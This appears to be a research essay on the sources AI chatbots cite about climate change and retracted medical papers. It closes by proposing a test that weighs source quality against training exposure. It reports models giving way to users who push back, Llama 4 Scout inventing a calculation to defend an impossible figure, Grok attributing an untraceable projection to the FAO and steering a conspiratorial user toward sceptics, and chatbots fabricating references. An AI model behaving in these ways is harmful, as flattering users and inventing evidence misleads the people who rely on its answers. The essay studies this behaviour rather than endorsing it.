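### How far checking online repairs the fault

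A search tool can find a retraction notice that the model did not learn in training. In mid-2025, Labenbacher and colleagues tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers, 13 of them medical. For each paper, they asked for an overview of its topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and then asked whether and why the journal had retracted it. The first column of figures shows how many retracted papers a tool included in its overview or list of articles without a warning.

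| Tool | Cited without a warning, out of 15 | All five answers correct, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | 2 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 3 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Gemini | 3 | 6 |
| Claude | 6 | 7 |
| Perplexity | 6 | 5 |
| Consensus | 6 | 0 |
| ScienceOS | 6 | 0 |
| SciSpace | 8 | 0 |

The last three tools, which their makers market for research, did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that they rely on databases that are slow to record retractions. Tools also got credit if they failed to find the paper, so a low number in the first column does not prove that a tool checks for retractions. Answers that called a paper "controversial" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong.

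In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) took conclusions from 93 retracted stem cell papers and asked chatbots which study had reached each one. ChatGPT-4o drew on a retracted paper in 74 answers and mentioned a retraction in about 46. Grok 3 drew on one in 69 answers and mentioned a retraction in 32. Because the questions practically asked for the retracted paper, the only mistake was to name it without mentioning the retraction. DeepSeek-V3 used only one retracted paper, mainly because it fabricated references in 82 of its answers.

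The best evidence that a product can reduce its citations of retracted papers comes from Consensus. *MIT Technology Review*, in a 2025 article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, tested four research tools with questions based on 21 retracted papers. Elicit cited 5 of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without a warning. Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources, and in a later test it cited only 5. So online access alone isn't enough. A tool also has to check current retraction records, and even then it will cite some retracted papers.

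Small tests by librarians show that AI search tools still handle retracted papers unevenly. Tay's *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* describes a test using one retracted paper on mentoring in science. Ai2 ScholarQA flagged the retraction, while SciSpace and several others summarised the paper without mentioning it. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes a search in which Consensus gave no warning about a retracted breast cancer paper but linked to the publisher's page, where a reader would see the retraction notice.

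*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes that benchmarks for AI research systems should penalise such omissions with the score

1 − retracted papers cited as support without a warning / all citations that support a claim.

An answer with ten supporting citations would score 0.8 if two of them were to retracted papers and carried no warning. A developer can calculate this score automatically from public records, so it would be a practical target for training. But an answer supported by ten case reports would score a perfect 1 as long as no journal had retracted them.

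Journals retract only a small share of weak studies, and many medical claims online never pass through a journal. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports on a study in which researchers asked six chatbots common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, conditions for which some clinics sell stem cell treatments. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers. Retraction databases don't cover clinics' web pages, so a chatbot would have to judge the evidence behind the treatments.

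## Climate change: what has been tested

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate panel, states how confident it is in many of its findings. A chatbot can therefore compare a climate lobby group's claims with graded conclusions, even though the evidence on the group's web page, like that on a private clinic's, has no grade it can look up.

The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. According to the German research institute SWP (2025), IPCC scientists synthesise tens of thousands of articles into a full report of about 8,000 pages.

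### Confidence levels as a yardstick

IPCC scientists rate their confidence in a finding as very low, low, medium, high or very high, based on the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence. When they can estimate a probability, they use fixed terms, such as "likely" for at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%.

The panel's 2021 report puts climate sensitivity at 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. The very likely range is 2 to 5 °C, with high confidence in the lower limit but only medium confidence in the upper. A chatbot that ruled out values above 5 °C would therefore overstate the evidence, even if it cited a paper in a leading journal.

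Some questions about climate are settled and others are open. The same report states that human influence has unequivocally warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land, but it assigns low confidence to any long-term trend in the total number of tropical cyclones. Some policy questions are open partly because they depend on values. Evidence can show how a carbon tax would affect emissions, but evidence alone can't settle how much people today should pay to protect people in 2100.

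Confidence levels are a limited measure of whether a chatbot cites good sources. Like the GRADE ratings in medicine, they describe conclusions rather than sources, so a chatbot can get the level right and still cite a poor source. They also go out of date, because they don't reflect strong studies published since the last cycle of reports. SWP expects the next cycle to end in 2029 or 2030.

*LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compared what people ask about climate with the contents of the latest IPCC reports and found that the topics matched closely. Existing tests of language models concentrate on a narrow part of climate knowledge and a few question types, while people also want advice, help with writing and information about policy.

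### Facts, evidence and confidence in 33 models

University College London and UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, presented a broader test on 16 November 2026 at COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya. It covered up to 33 models in 13 languages. The table combines figures from the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth and *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

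| Task | Models | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Established climate knowledge | Strongest | 88–96% |
| Confidence levels of IPCC findings | Flagship | about 78% |
| Confidence levels of IPCC findings | Smallest open-weight | 47% |
| Whether evidence supports or contradicts a claim | Strongest | 71–77% |
| Combined effect of two climate policies | Average | 33.8% |

The figure for judging evidence is the most relevant to citations. A model can state that humans are warming the planet without consulting any source, because many versions of that statement appear throughout its training text. To cite a paper for the claim, it also has to recognise whether the paper supports it. A model could state the claim correctly but cite a study that argues against it.

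Whether 71 to 77% is a good score depends on how many answers the models could choose from. iXBT reports that the weakest models scored below 40%. That would be worse than guessing between two options, so there were probably at least three, such as "supports", "contradicts" and "not enough information". If there were three equally common answers, guessing would score 33%, and the strongest models would be 57 to 66% of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

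Climate misinformation can make this judgement harder because it often imitates science. Science News' *Spotting climate misinformation with AI requires expertly trained models* reports on 2025 research in which general-purpose models, including GPT-4 and Llama, were worse at classifying false climate claims than models trained on data selected by experts. Developers have since released much stronger general-purpose models, so the gap may have narrowed.

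A perfect score on the evidence task would show only that a model recognises when evidence supports a claim, and even a weak study can support a claim. The task with the IPCC's confidence levels comes closer to measuring whether a model knows how strong the evidence is. But the model may remember the levels, because the IPCC prints them in brackets after many of its findings and other documents repeat the findings with the brackets.

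*Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) uses a design that can distinguish recall from judgement. The researchers took findings and their stated confidence levels from the US National Climate Assessment. They first asked models for the confidence level "based on the scientific consensus". They then supplied descriptions of the evidence and the gaps in the research, and told the models to use only this material. If a model's answers improve as it receives more of the evidence, it is doing more than recalling the published confidence level.

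The researchers also scored near misses more leniently than serious errors. With the four levels in order from low to very high, the ranked probability score in its usual form is

RPS = (P₁ − T₁)² + (P₂ − T₂)² + (P₃ − T₃)²,

where P₁ is the probability the model gives to the lowest level, P₂ to the lowest two and P₃ to the lowest three. Each T is 1 if the true level lies within that group and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true level is "very high", a model that is certain of "high" scores 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, and one that is certain of "low" scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Ordinary accuracy would count both answers as equally wrong, although only the second would seriously mislead a reader.

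The models in the UNESCO study also did poorly when two policies interacted. The researchers used En-ROADS, a climate and energy simulator, to determine whether the combined effect was greater than, less than or equal to the sum of the separate effects. The models' accuracy was close to the 33.3% expected from chance, and according to iXBT, their estimates of the temperature change were even less reliable. Yet they identified the direction of a single policy's effect with up to 94.5% accuracy. People write about whether one policy reduces emissions much more often than they write about a particular pair of policies, so the contrast is consistent with models depending on what is in their training text. It doesn't prove this, because a well-informed person without a simulator would also struggle with the pairs.

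The results by language come closer to testing the effect of exposure, because the amount of training text varies by language while the evidence for warming stays the same. Five models averaged 88.6% in English and 78.3% in Swahili, with Urdu (81.4%), Bengali and Hindi (both 83.6%) in between. The UNESCO researchers attribute the differences partly to how much digital text is available. Models may also score lower in Swahili because they understand the questions less well, whatever they know about climate. The gap between English and Swahili ranged from under three percentage points in the most consistent model to more than 16 in the weakest, so a shortage of text does not affect all models equally.

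### When the user disagrees

The UNESCO researchers also challenged 15 models that had answered correctly. They first simply disagreed, then claimed expertise and presented fabricated evidence. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, and all 15 models abandoned correct answers to some questions. According to allAfrica's *AI Gets Climate Science Right* (2026), some models could be led to agree that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

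Some reports make this result sound worse than it was. Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* reports that models moved away from correct facts eight times out of ten after mild disagreement. TechCentral.ie's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* reports that eight out of ten models changed their responses. Down To Earth and allAfrica instead report that, of the answers that changed, about 80% did so at the first objection. If every answer was correct at the start, about a third of all answers eventually changed, including the 25% to 28% that changed at the first objection.

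The models gave way less often in a smaller test from 2025. For *EcoEval*, a benchmark presented at a workshop that year, Lechtenbörger, Pataranutaporn and Maes asked eight commercial models for climate figures and then objected to the answers. When the simulated user only said "I don't think that is true", the models adopted the user's position in 8.3% of 180 responses. When the user claimed to have read a figure twice the true one, the share rose to 22.8%.

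The type of question may explain the difference between the two studies. A model can revise a true-or-false answer by switching to the only alternative, but it has no obvious replacement for a number until the user suggests one. Plausible errors also had more influence in EcoEval. When the user's first message included a wrong figure, the models moved towards it in 32% of cases if it was half the true value, 19% if it was double, and 11% if it had the wrong sign.

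In one EcoEval conversation, a user asked Llama 4 Scout how much of the heat that the planet gained between 1971 and 2010 went into the oceans. The model correctly answered about 93% and named a suitable source, the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report. But it added that the figure was based on papers from 2005 and 2009, which could not have covered the whole period because they appeared before it ended. When the user replied that the correct answer was 180, the model abandoned its answer and invented a calculation to justify 180%, which is impossible.

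A model can defend the scientific consensus without weighing the evidence for it. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) measured how three open models responded to users who expressed concern or scepticism about climate science. None fell into false balance, which means presenting a settled question as if two views had similar support. With a sceptical user, Llama's score for language asserting the consensus rose from 0.066 to 0.185, Qwen's rose by 0.054 while its tone softened, and Mistral's hardly changed. Concern had almost no effect on any of the models. Since scepticism adds no evidence for the consensus, Llama's stronger assertion must have been a response to the user's attitude.

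The two findings are compatible. iXBT reports that accuracy in the UNESCO study fell when the user argued, but did not change when the user only claimed to be a sceptic, a scientist or a policy adviser.

### Searches for climate denial films

All of these tests scored answers, not citations. No published audit appears to have graded the sources that chatbots cite on climate change by the quality of their science. Petiska's early study of references in environmental science looked at their age, citation counts and journals rather than the quality of their science. Otherwise, there are only smaller tests and reports showing which sources a product offered under particular conditions.

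In 2024, Jutta Haider, a professor of library and information science at the University of Borås in Sweden, asked Microsoft's Copilot about *Climate: The Movie*, a film that disputes the scientific consensus on climate change. *AI-Powered Web Search Gives Climate Deniers and Conspiracy Theorists Free Rein* (Haider, 2024) reports that Copilot described the film as a documentary with "a different perspective on the climate change debate". The answer linked to the film on YouTube and Vimeo, to mostly positive reviews on IMDb, and to the film's distributor, the CLINTEL Foundation. These pages were real, and many probably supported Copilot's description, since they promoted the film.

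Haider tried other films, books and podcasts and found that Copilot's answers were usually better when Wikipedia had a page on the work. In those cases, Copilot linked to at least one article that described the work as misleading. The clearest example was the Europäisches Institut für Klima und Energie (EIKE), a German organisation that disputes climate science and had a Wikipedia page in German but not in English. Copilot largely repeated EIKE's description of itself when Haider used the English name, but called it a lobby organisation that spreads misinformation when she used the German name.

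The evidence about EIKE was the same in both languages, so the difference must come from what Copilot could find or remember. A Wikipedia page may have appeared in the search results, giving Copilot a critical source to cite. But the German name would also bring up articles from German newspapers, which write more about a German organisation. The films with Wikipedia pages are often older and better known, so critics have had more time and reason to write about them. Haider says she made no systematic comparison. A stronger test would be to ask the same product the same question with and without the Wikipedia page in its search results.

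Her examples still show a weakness of search that better judgement in the model would only partly fix. If almost every page about an obscure film comes from people who promote it, the model has no good source to choose. Researchers call this a data void. The model could decline to summarise the film, or warn that it had found only promotional material. An encyclopedia page can fill the void, but only if its editors rely on good sources. CAAD's *COP LOOK LISTEN ISSUE 09* (2025), a newsletter from a coalition against climate disinformation, contrasts Wikipedia's clear editorial policies with the lack of accountability behind AI-written sites such as Grokipedia.

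### Two users and the same questions

Haider varied the subject of the question, while Global Witness, a campaign group, varied the description of the person asking it. During the COP30 climate conference in November 2025, its researchers gave ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI one of two descriptions, neither of which mentioned climate. The conventional user liked scientists, supported lockdowns during the pandemic and trusted institutions and mainstream media. The conspiratorial user disliked scientists, thought that COVID-19 was not real and preferred online influencers.

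Both users then asked the same seven questions, including who they could trust to tell them the truth about climate. The table summarises the answers reported in Global Witness's *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025).

| Chatbot | Recommended to the conventional user | Recommended to the conspiratorial user |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | Climate scientists and journalists | "Climate truth-tellers", including people whom the fact-checking site DeSmog lists as spreading misinformation |
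| ChatGPT | Climate scientists, international institutions and established media | Climate scientists, followed by sceptics with warnings about their reliability |
| Meta AI | Climate activists and official climate bodies | Much the same |

Within each product, the evidence on climate and the model's training were the same for both users, so neither can explain why Grok's recommendations changed. The user's description must have changed them, unless the difference was random. That makes the description a sixth possible cause of a citation, and an audit that uses only neutral questions would miss it.

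Grok also told the conspiratorial user that it had chosen people by "how often they get amplified in sceptic circles right now". If this was true, Grok selected by popularity within a group the user already preferred. But the experiment by Jinadu and colleagues showed that a model's account of its own choices is weak evidence.

Grok also gave the same user a projection, attributed to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organisation, of a 15% shortfall in calories by 2030 under net zero, the goal of cutting emissions until removals balance any that remain. Global Witness searched for the projection and found no trace of it. A user who distrusts official bodies may still find a claim more convincing when it seems to come from one.

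Some of the difference between the users may be chance, because Global Witness describes only one set of questions for each user and no repeated runs. The conspiratorial user had also asked for influencers, so a chatbot that named some was partly following instructions. ChatGPT named sceptics and added that the broader scientific community disputes many of their claims, which suggests one way to answer such a request without misleading the user.

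### Grok's changing answers

Grok had already drawn criticism in May 2025, when Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, asked it whether climate change was an urgent threat to the planet. Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reported that Grok's answer included findings from NASA and NOAA, the US space and ocean agencies, but set them against the claims of people who play down the risks. Dessler said that earlier versions of Grok had not promoted such views and that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini stated the scientific consensus.

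Grok's caution was partly defensible, because whether a threat is "urgent" depends on values and timescales as well as measurements. But Grok presented weak claims alongside the findings of two scientific agencies, which could lead a reader to think the evidence was evenly divided.

Dessler's comparison with earlier versions suggests that xAI's decisions had an effect, because the scientific evidence had not changed enough to justify a new answer. Grok's answer to a reporter was that xAI had tried to make it politically neutral, and the company did not comment. xAI may also have trained the new version on different text, so the change could have come from the training data, later training or the instructions for the product.

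Results for Grok also vary between tests. In EcoEval, Grok 4 was among the models least likely to accept a user's false figure, and it cited NOAA, NASA and the Scripps Institution of Oceanography when it rejected an inflated concentration of carbon dioxide. A few months later, Grok gave the conspiratorial user in Global Witness's test a list of climate sceptics. EcoEval used the programming interface with tools disabled and asked for numbers, while Global Witness used the public chatbot and asked for names of people. A model that rejects a false measurement can therefore still direct users to climate sceptics.

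Chatbots can also produce unreliable sources that other chatbots may later find. Lechtenbörger and colleagues asked the eight models to invent climate data for a newspaper article, a scientific paper or a tweet, using 15 prompts for each kind of text. For data supporting denial of human-caused warming, the models refused 17% of the requests for newspaper articles, 19% for scientific papers and 21% for tweets. For alarmist data, which exaggerated the warming, they refused 9%, 10% and 23%. Apart from the higher rate for alarmist tweets, the differences amount to a handful of prompts. Only Claude 4 Sonnet refused more than half the time.

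This experiment shows that most of the models would write a scientific paper making a false claim. It did not test whether models accept a false claim more readily when it comes from such a paper. AFP's *AI-generated disinformation tactics spotted ahead of COP30* (2025) mentions a real document of a similar kind, supposedly written by Grok 3, that wrongly dismissed the credibility of the IPCC's climate models. Once such a text is online, a search tool may return it and a crawler may copy it.

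### The sceptics' objection

Some climate sceptics think chatbots are confident about climate change because of the text they were trained on. Joe Nalven makes this case in *AI models and their “knowledge” of climate change* (2026), a post on the blog of Judith Curry, a climatologist who has long criticised the IPCC. He argues that models match patterns in text that presents the mainstream view as authoritative. He complains that they treat consensus as empirical proof and don't distinguish precautionary policy from established fact, or secure observations, such as rising carbon dioxide, from less certain projections of temperature in 2100.

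Nalven then gave several models four documents that challenge the mainstream view and describes the result as a "paradigm shift". The documents were a report for the US Department of Energy by Curry and others, a post from Curry's blog, an essay by Nalven and a magazine article. His test shows that the models respond to documents they are given. It doesn't show that the new answers were better, or that the earlier ones depended on how often sources appeared in the training data, because a model that weighs evidence should also respond to new documents. In Naphade's experiments, models changed well over half of their answers when every document in the prompt opposed those answers. Nalven would have needed a second set of documents, equally long and equally one-sided in the other direction, to see whether the content of his own set made the difference.

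His explanation of the original answers is still plausible. Krestnikov's small models gave the more frequent answer when the competing answers came from a coherent rule, and sceptical writers often repeat a coherent alternative. Nalven also has a point about policy. When Lechtenbörger and colleagues asked models to design a climate policy without giving them a goal, the models generally proposed measures that would reduce warming. That goal is widely shared, but it doesn't follow from measurements alone.

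The usual reply is that institutional text dominates because the evidence does. Scientists in many countries have measured warming with thermometers, ocean instruments and satellites, and their results led to the articles that the IPCC assesses. If the reply is right, the frequency of a claim carries information about its truth. Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change a belief, makes the disagreement more precise:

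odds after seeing the agreement = odds before × P(agreement if the claim is true) / P(agreement if it is false).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the claim starts with a 50% probability and that institutions would agree this strongly 90% of the time if it were true. If they would agree this strongly only 9% of the time if it were false, their agreement multiplies the odds by ten and raises the probability to 91%. If they would agree this strongly 90% of the time either way, the probability stays at 50%. The sceptics' argument holds only if the second case is close to the truth.

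If the IPCC wrote alarming text regardless of the evidence, it would have little reason to publish low-confidence findings, such as its admission that it can't identify a long-term trend in the number of tropical cyclones. The independent kinds of measurement also count against that possibility. These points are about scientific institutions. They can justify trusting the model's answer, but they don't show that the model reached it by weighing evidence.

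High scores on established facts, such as the 88 to 96% in the UNESCO study, can't show whether a model's citations reflect the quality of the evidence or how often the sources appear in training data. A model that assesses evidence and one that only repeats the most frequent claim would both answer that humans are causing global warming, and both would probably cite the IPCC.

*AI sees climate change as "hotter" than experts do* (Tamang, 2025) offers some evidence from less settled questions. Tamang gave GPT models statements about climate impacts from the IPCC's 2023 synthesis report and asked how confident they were in each. The models often overestimated the impacts relative to the IPCC's assessment, and did so more when told to answer as a climate scientist.

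This supports the sceptics' suspicion that models exaggerate but contradicts their claim that models simply repeat the IPCC, because models that did so would have given the right confidence levels. News reports and campaign material often leave out the levels, and the models may have learned from those versions. The models may also favour "high confidence" because it is a common label in the IPCC's reports. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to count how often each statement appears in an open corpus with and without its confidence level.

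## A test for citations on climate change

Counting the IPCC's statements in an open corpus could explain why models overstate the IPCC's confidence, but not why they cite one source over another. To explain that choice, researchers need to know which sources the model could have cited, how strong each one is, how often it occurred in the training data and where the search tool ranked it. None of the studies described so far measured all four for the same sources. A test on climate change could, mostly by combining methods that researchers have already used separately.

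### Questions and runs

The questions would come from findings in the IPCC's latest reports, for example 20 each at low, medium, high and very high confidence. On settled questions, most sources agree, so a model that cites any well-known source will usually cite an acceptable one. When confidence is low, as it is for the long-term trend in the number of tropical cyclones, studies conflict and their methods matter more.

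Each model would answer all 80 questions 20 times with search on and 20 times with search off, giving 3,200 answers per model. The repetition is needed because search results vary from run to run. But the same few sources keep coming up in answers to the same question, so those answers are not independent observations, and the precision of the results depends mainly on the number of questions and sources.

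The questions should not ask for "influential" papers, because that would favour famous ones. A second version of the questions could ask for the strongest evidence. If a model cites better sources only in that version, it can select good evidence but does not do so by default.

### Recording the choice set

When search is on, researchers need a list of every page the search tool returned, in order. The citations in the answer can't replace this list, because a system can retrieve pages that it doesn't cite, or write from memory and add citations afterwards, as Żatuchin (2026) notes in *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands*. Suppose 20% of the sources a model cites are strong. The model favoured strong sources if 10% of the pages it received were strong, but weak ones if half were.

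Some programming interfaces return the full list, although the public product may behave differently. Researchers could also replace the search tool with a saved set of pages, so that they know exactly what the model received and can shuffle the order. This would test the model but not the company's search.

The IPCC's references are a natural starting point for testing answers that models give from memory. In *Tracking and Mitigating Climate Change*, Kramer and Neylon (2022) extracted 17,420 DOIs, the permanent identifiers of publications, from the panel's 2022 report on climate impacts. They matched 16,325 to a public registry and linked these to data on open access.

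The IPCC's references can't be the whole list, because they cover a shrinking share of the research. The peer-reviewed literature on climate change grew by 14.7% a year from 1990 to 2023, doubling every 5.1 years, according to Ford, Biesbroek and colleagues in *Recommendations for producing knowledge syntheses to inform climate change assessments*. For the first assessment report, the number of studies the IPCC cited was equal to 60% of all climate studies in a major index. For the sixth, it was about 15%, according to Al Khourdajie (2025), who gives both figures in *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments*.

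Part of this decline may reflect stricter selection, as Al Khourdajie acknowledges, so a place on the list is some evidence of quality, but absence from it is much weaker evidence of poor quality. Carbon Brief's *What 13,500 citations reveal about the IPCC’s climate science report* found that 99.95% of the references in the panel's 2021 report were in English and three-quarters had at least one author based in the United States or the United Kingdom. If researchers treated unlisted papers as weak, they would mark down a good study in Chinese and credit a model for preferring English-language papers, which it probably saw more often in training. The list therefore needs papers from broader database searches, as well as the lobby reports and blog posts that a model might cite instead.

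Even with a good list, answers given with search off depend on both whether the model would choose a paper and whether it can name it. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) asked three models who wrote each of 9,108 papers. For papers with at most two citations, more than 98% of the names were wrong or missing on average. For papers with more than 4,096 citations, the figure was 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

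But when GPT-4o only had to pick the right team of authors from four options, it scored 79% on the least-cited papers, after a correction for guessing. Harder options lowered the score but left it far above chance. A model may therefore have learned something about a paper that it can't name unaided. A third condition, in which the model chooses from a list of titles without searching, would separate its preferences from its ability to recall references.

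### What counts as one source

The paper by Ford and colleagues is available from the journal *Nature Climate Change* and from the repository of Wageningen University. Counting sources by website would treat these two copies as separate sources and group the journal's copy with everything else on nature.com, including news and comment.

Żatuchin, who works for a company that sells tools for monitoring brands in AI answers, shows how much such decisions can matter. The main dataset had 131,514 citations from answers about 66 brands. Of these, 23,027 linked to a Google redirect address that hid the publisher. Under the original labels, only one Gemini citation was to a company website. After Żatuchin recovered the publishers' names from another field, there were 1,477.

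Grouping addresses by domain also treated a business newspaper and another service as a single source, vz.lt, which was the domain cited most often in Lithuanian. Perplexity supplied 69% of all the citations, so percentages for the whole dataset mostly describe Perplexity.

Researchers should count citations to research papers by DOI and citations to everything else by individual page, rather than by website. A press release about a study should count separately from the study, because it contains much less of the evidence. Researchers should merge copies of the same document, but record how many copies the model received.

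### Rating quality with the names hidden

At least three climate scientists would rate each source as evidence for the particular claim. They would see the full text without its authors, institutions, journal or citation count, and would not know which sources the models had cited. They could give up to four points for each of four criteria: how directly the evidence bears on the claim, how well the methods suit the question, how the authors handle uncertainty, and how well independent evidence agrees. Dividing the total by 16 gives a score Q from 0 to 1, so a source with 4, 3, 3 and 2 points would score 0.75.

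Running a search 20 times for one question can return hundreds of different pages, too many for scientists to read. The scientists could rate every cited source and a random sample of the uncited pages, and the researchers could correct for the sampling in the analysis.

The criteria must not reward prestige. If a source earned points for a well-known publisher or a named author, as in the scoring by Jin and colleagues, a model that favored famous names would appear to favor high-quality sources. The agreement criterion carries some of the same risk, because scientists know the results of famous papers best. Researchers should repeat the analysis without that criterion.

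Hiding the names also works badly for the most famous sources. A specialist would recognise the Sherwood assessment from its first page. The raters should report which sources they recognised, so that researchers can check whether the results change when those sources are excluded. That check would leave out many of the most widely mentioned sources, which would make the estimate of exposure less precise.

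Using a language model as the rater would be cheaper but riskier. Al Khourdajie argues that current AI literature tools can't critically appraise a study's methods or weigh conflicting findings. This is a judgement from an essay, not an experimental result, but Polzak and colleagues also found that models gave weak medical studies too much credit. The rater could also share the tested model's preferences, since Alemohammad and colleagues found that models from different companies favoured much the same papers. It would then give high ratings to the papers the tested model cites, and the test would show an effect of quality even if neither model had assessed the evidence.

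### Counting exposure

*Infini-gram* (2024) describes a text index that counts how often a string of words occurs in a corpus of trillions of tokens. Public versions cover several corpora, including Dolma and the main corpus used to train the Olmo 2 models. *SCIENCEMETER* (2025) used the index to compare ten scientific fields by counting how often each field's specialised terms occurred in Dolma. These counts measure exposure to a field rather than to individual papers, so they would give the Sherwood assessment the same score as an obscure paper on the same subject.

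For each of 6,048 papers, Zhong and colleagues searched the Olmo 2 corpus for passages containing both the title and the first author's name. The median count was zero in every group of papers with fewer than 4,097 citations. In the most-cited group, the mean was 661, but it fell to 18 when the researchers capitalised every word of the title. One paper accounted for about 42% of the matches in that group. Zhong and colleagues concluded that such counts were unreliable and used citation counts instead.

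That would be the wrong remedy for a test of quality against exposure. Researchers cite a paper partly because they find it convincing, so citation count already includes some of what Q is supposed to measure. The search terms were also narrow because they used the first author's full name, such as "Ashish Vaswani", while reference lists usually give "Vaswani, A." and running text usually gives "Vaswani et al."

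A better count would add up the forms people use to cite a source, without counting any reference twice. For the Sherwood assessment, these forms include "Sherwood et al. (2020)", the title in several capitalisations, and the DOI. This count would still have technical limits. *Counting Clues* (2025) notes that even a space before a word can change the count, that a query can combine at most four alternatives, and that two terms must occur within 1,000 tokens of each other to count as a joint mention.

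Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, adds two precautions. An exact-match count is only a minimum, because the search misses copies with a different quotation mark or line break. A broken index also returns zero matches, so each batch of searches should begin with a phrase known to be in the corpus. To count copies of a text rather than mentions of it, Nik Khah recommends searching for sentences of 10 to 16 words, because longer passages often fail to match.

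The index can also retrieve the documents behind a count. Researchers should read a random sample of these, since a thousand mentions of a lobby report may include several hundred that explain its errors.

These counts apply directly only to models trained on the indexed text. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish their training data, and an open corpus may be a poor substitute. Nik Khah counted how often 747 sentences from the middle of six classic novels appeared in the training data of two model families, Olmo 2 and Pythia. Famous lines were common in both, but the rank correlation between the two sets of counts was only 0.15. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats its index as a sample of the kind of text that models learn from, not as evidence of what any model was trained on.

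The main test should therefore use Olmo models, with commercial products as a secondary comparison. The count is incomplete even for Olmo 2, because the index leaves out the text used in the last stage of pretraining.

### The choice model

Researchers can now estimate how much each cause contributes. Let Q be a source's quality, F the number of times it occurs in the training data, and R its search rank, scored so that higher is better. The chance that the model cites source j is proportional to

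exp(a·Qⱼ + b·log₁₀Fⱼ + c·Rⱼ).

Dividing this value by the sum of the values for all sources in the choice set gives a probability. The coefficients a, b and c measure how strongly the model responds to quality, exposure and rank. Researchers choose the coefficients that make the observed citations most probable. When an answer cites several sources, they can treat it as a series of choices and remove each cited source before the next choice. For sources that never occur in the corpus, they would use F + 1 because zero has no logarithm.

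Economists call this a conditional logit model. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) used it to estimate, at the same time, how a software tool's description and its position affect whether language models choose it. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) applied it to AI shopping agents, using 3,756 to 3,953 choices from each of three models. The effects of position differed considerably between models, so each model in the climate test would need its own coefficients.

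Suppose sources A and B have the same search rank, so R cancels out. A is a careful study (Q = 1) that appears 100 times in the training data, and B is a poor study (Q = 0) that appears 10,000 times.

| Coefficients | Score of A | Score of B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 + 4 = 4 | B chosen 73% of the time |
| a = 3, b = 0.5 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 0 + 2 = 2 | A chosen 88% of the time |

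In the first row, the probability for B is e⁴ / (e³ + e⁴) = 0.73. Both models respond to quality and exposure, but they usually cite different sources.

The coefficients have different units, so a = 1 and b = 1 doesn't mean that the two causes matter equally. The ratio a/b is easier to interpret because it gives the number of tenfold increases in exposure that would make up for the whole difference between the worst and the best evidence. That number is one in the first row and six in the second, where the weak source would have to occur a million times as often as the strong one.

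The full analysis would also include terms for relevance, date, open access and the prestige of the journal or publisher. Relevance matters because an excellent study of sea level is no use for a question about cyclones, and date matters because a recent paper has had little time to collect mentions. Open access can affect what enters the training data and what a search tool can read.

In a logit model, the ratio between the probabilities of two options does not depend on what else is available (*Quantitative Methods in Finance*, 2026). This causes a problem when the search returns copies of a page. If it returned a second copy of B's page in the first example, the formula would reduce A's chance from 27% to 16%, even for a language model that recognises the two pages as identical. Merging copies avoids this, but Schuster and colleagues found that repetition does influence language models,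 so the number of copies should have its own term.

### Why famous, sound papers are the least informative

A test that contained mainly well-known sound papers and little-known poor ones could not separate the effects of quality and exposure. Suppose source C is strong and occurs 10,000 times in the training data, while source D is weak and occurs 100 times. The table compares this pair with A and B under three sets of coefficients.

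| Coefficients | C chosen over D | A chosen over B |
|---|---|---|
| a = 3, b = 0 (only quality matters) | 95% | 95% |
| a = 1, b = 1 (both matter) | 95% | 27% |
| a = 0, b = 1.5 (only exposure matters) | 95% | 5% |

A few dozen choices between A and B would be enough to distinguish these models, but no number of choices between C and D would. The test therefore needs many strong but obscure sources and many weak but widely copied ones. The strong sources could include careful studies in minor journals or in languages other than English. The weak ones could include lobby reports reposted across the web and papers with serious errors that other scientists have documented.

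Measurement errors also matter more when quality and exposure are correlated. Suppose that only exposure affects a model's choices, that quality and exposure have a correlation of 0.6, and that half the variation in the measured counts is noise. In an ordinary linear regression, with quality and true exposure measured in standard deviations, the coefficients should be 0 for quality and 1 for exposure. The regression would instead give about 0.37 and 0.39, because quality picks up part of the effect that the noisy count misses.

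A poor measure of exposure can make a model look like a better judge of evidence than it is, and careless quality ratings can make it look like a worse one. Researchers should report how well the raters agreed and how much the exposure counts changed with different search terms.

### Changing one cause at a time

Even with good measurements, the regression only finds associations. Widely mentioned papers may also have clearer titles or simpler conclusions, which could make a model more likely to cite them, and no term in the regression measures these traits. Experiments can address this problem by changing one cause directly.

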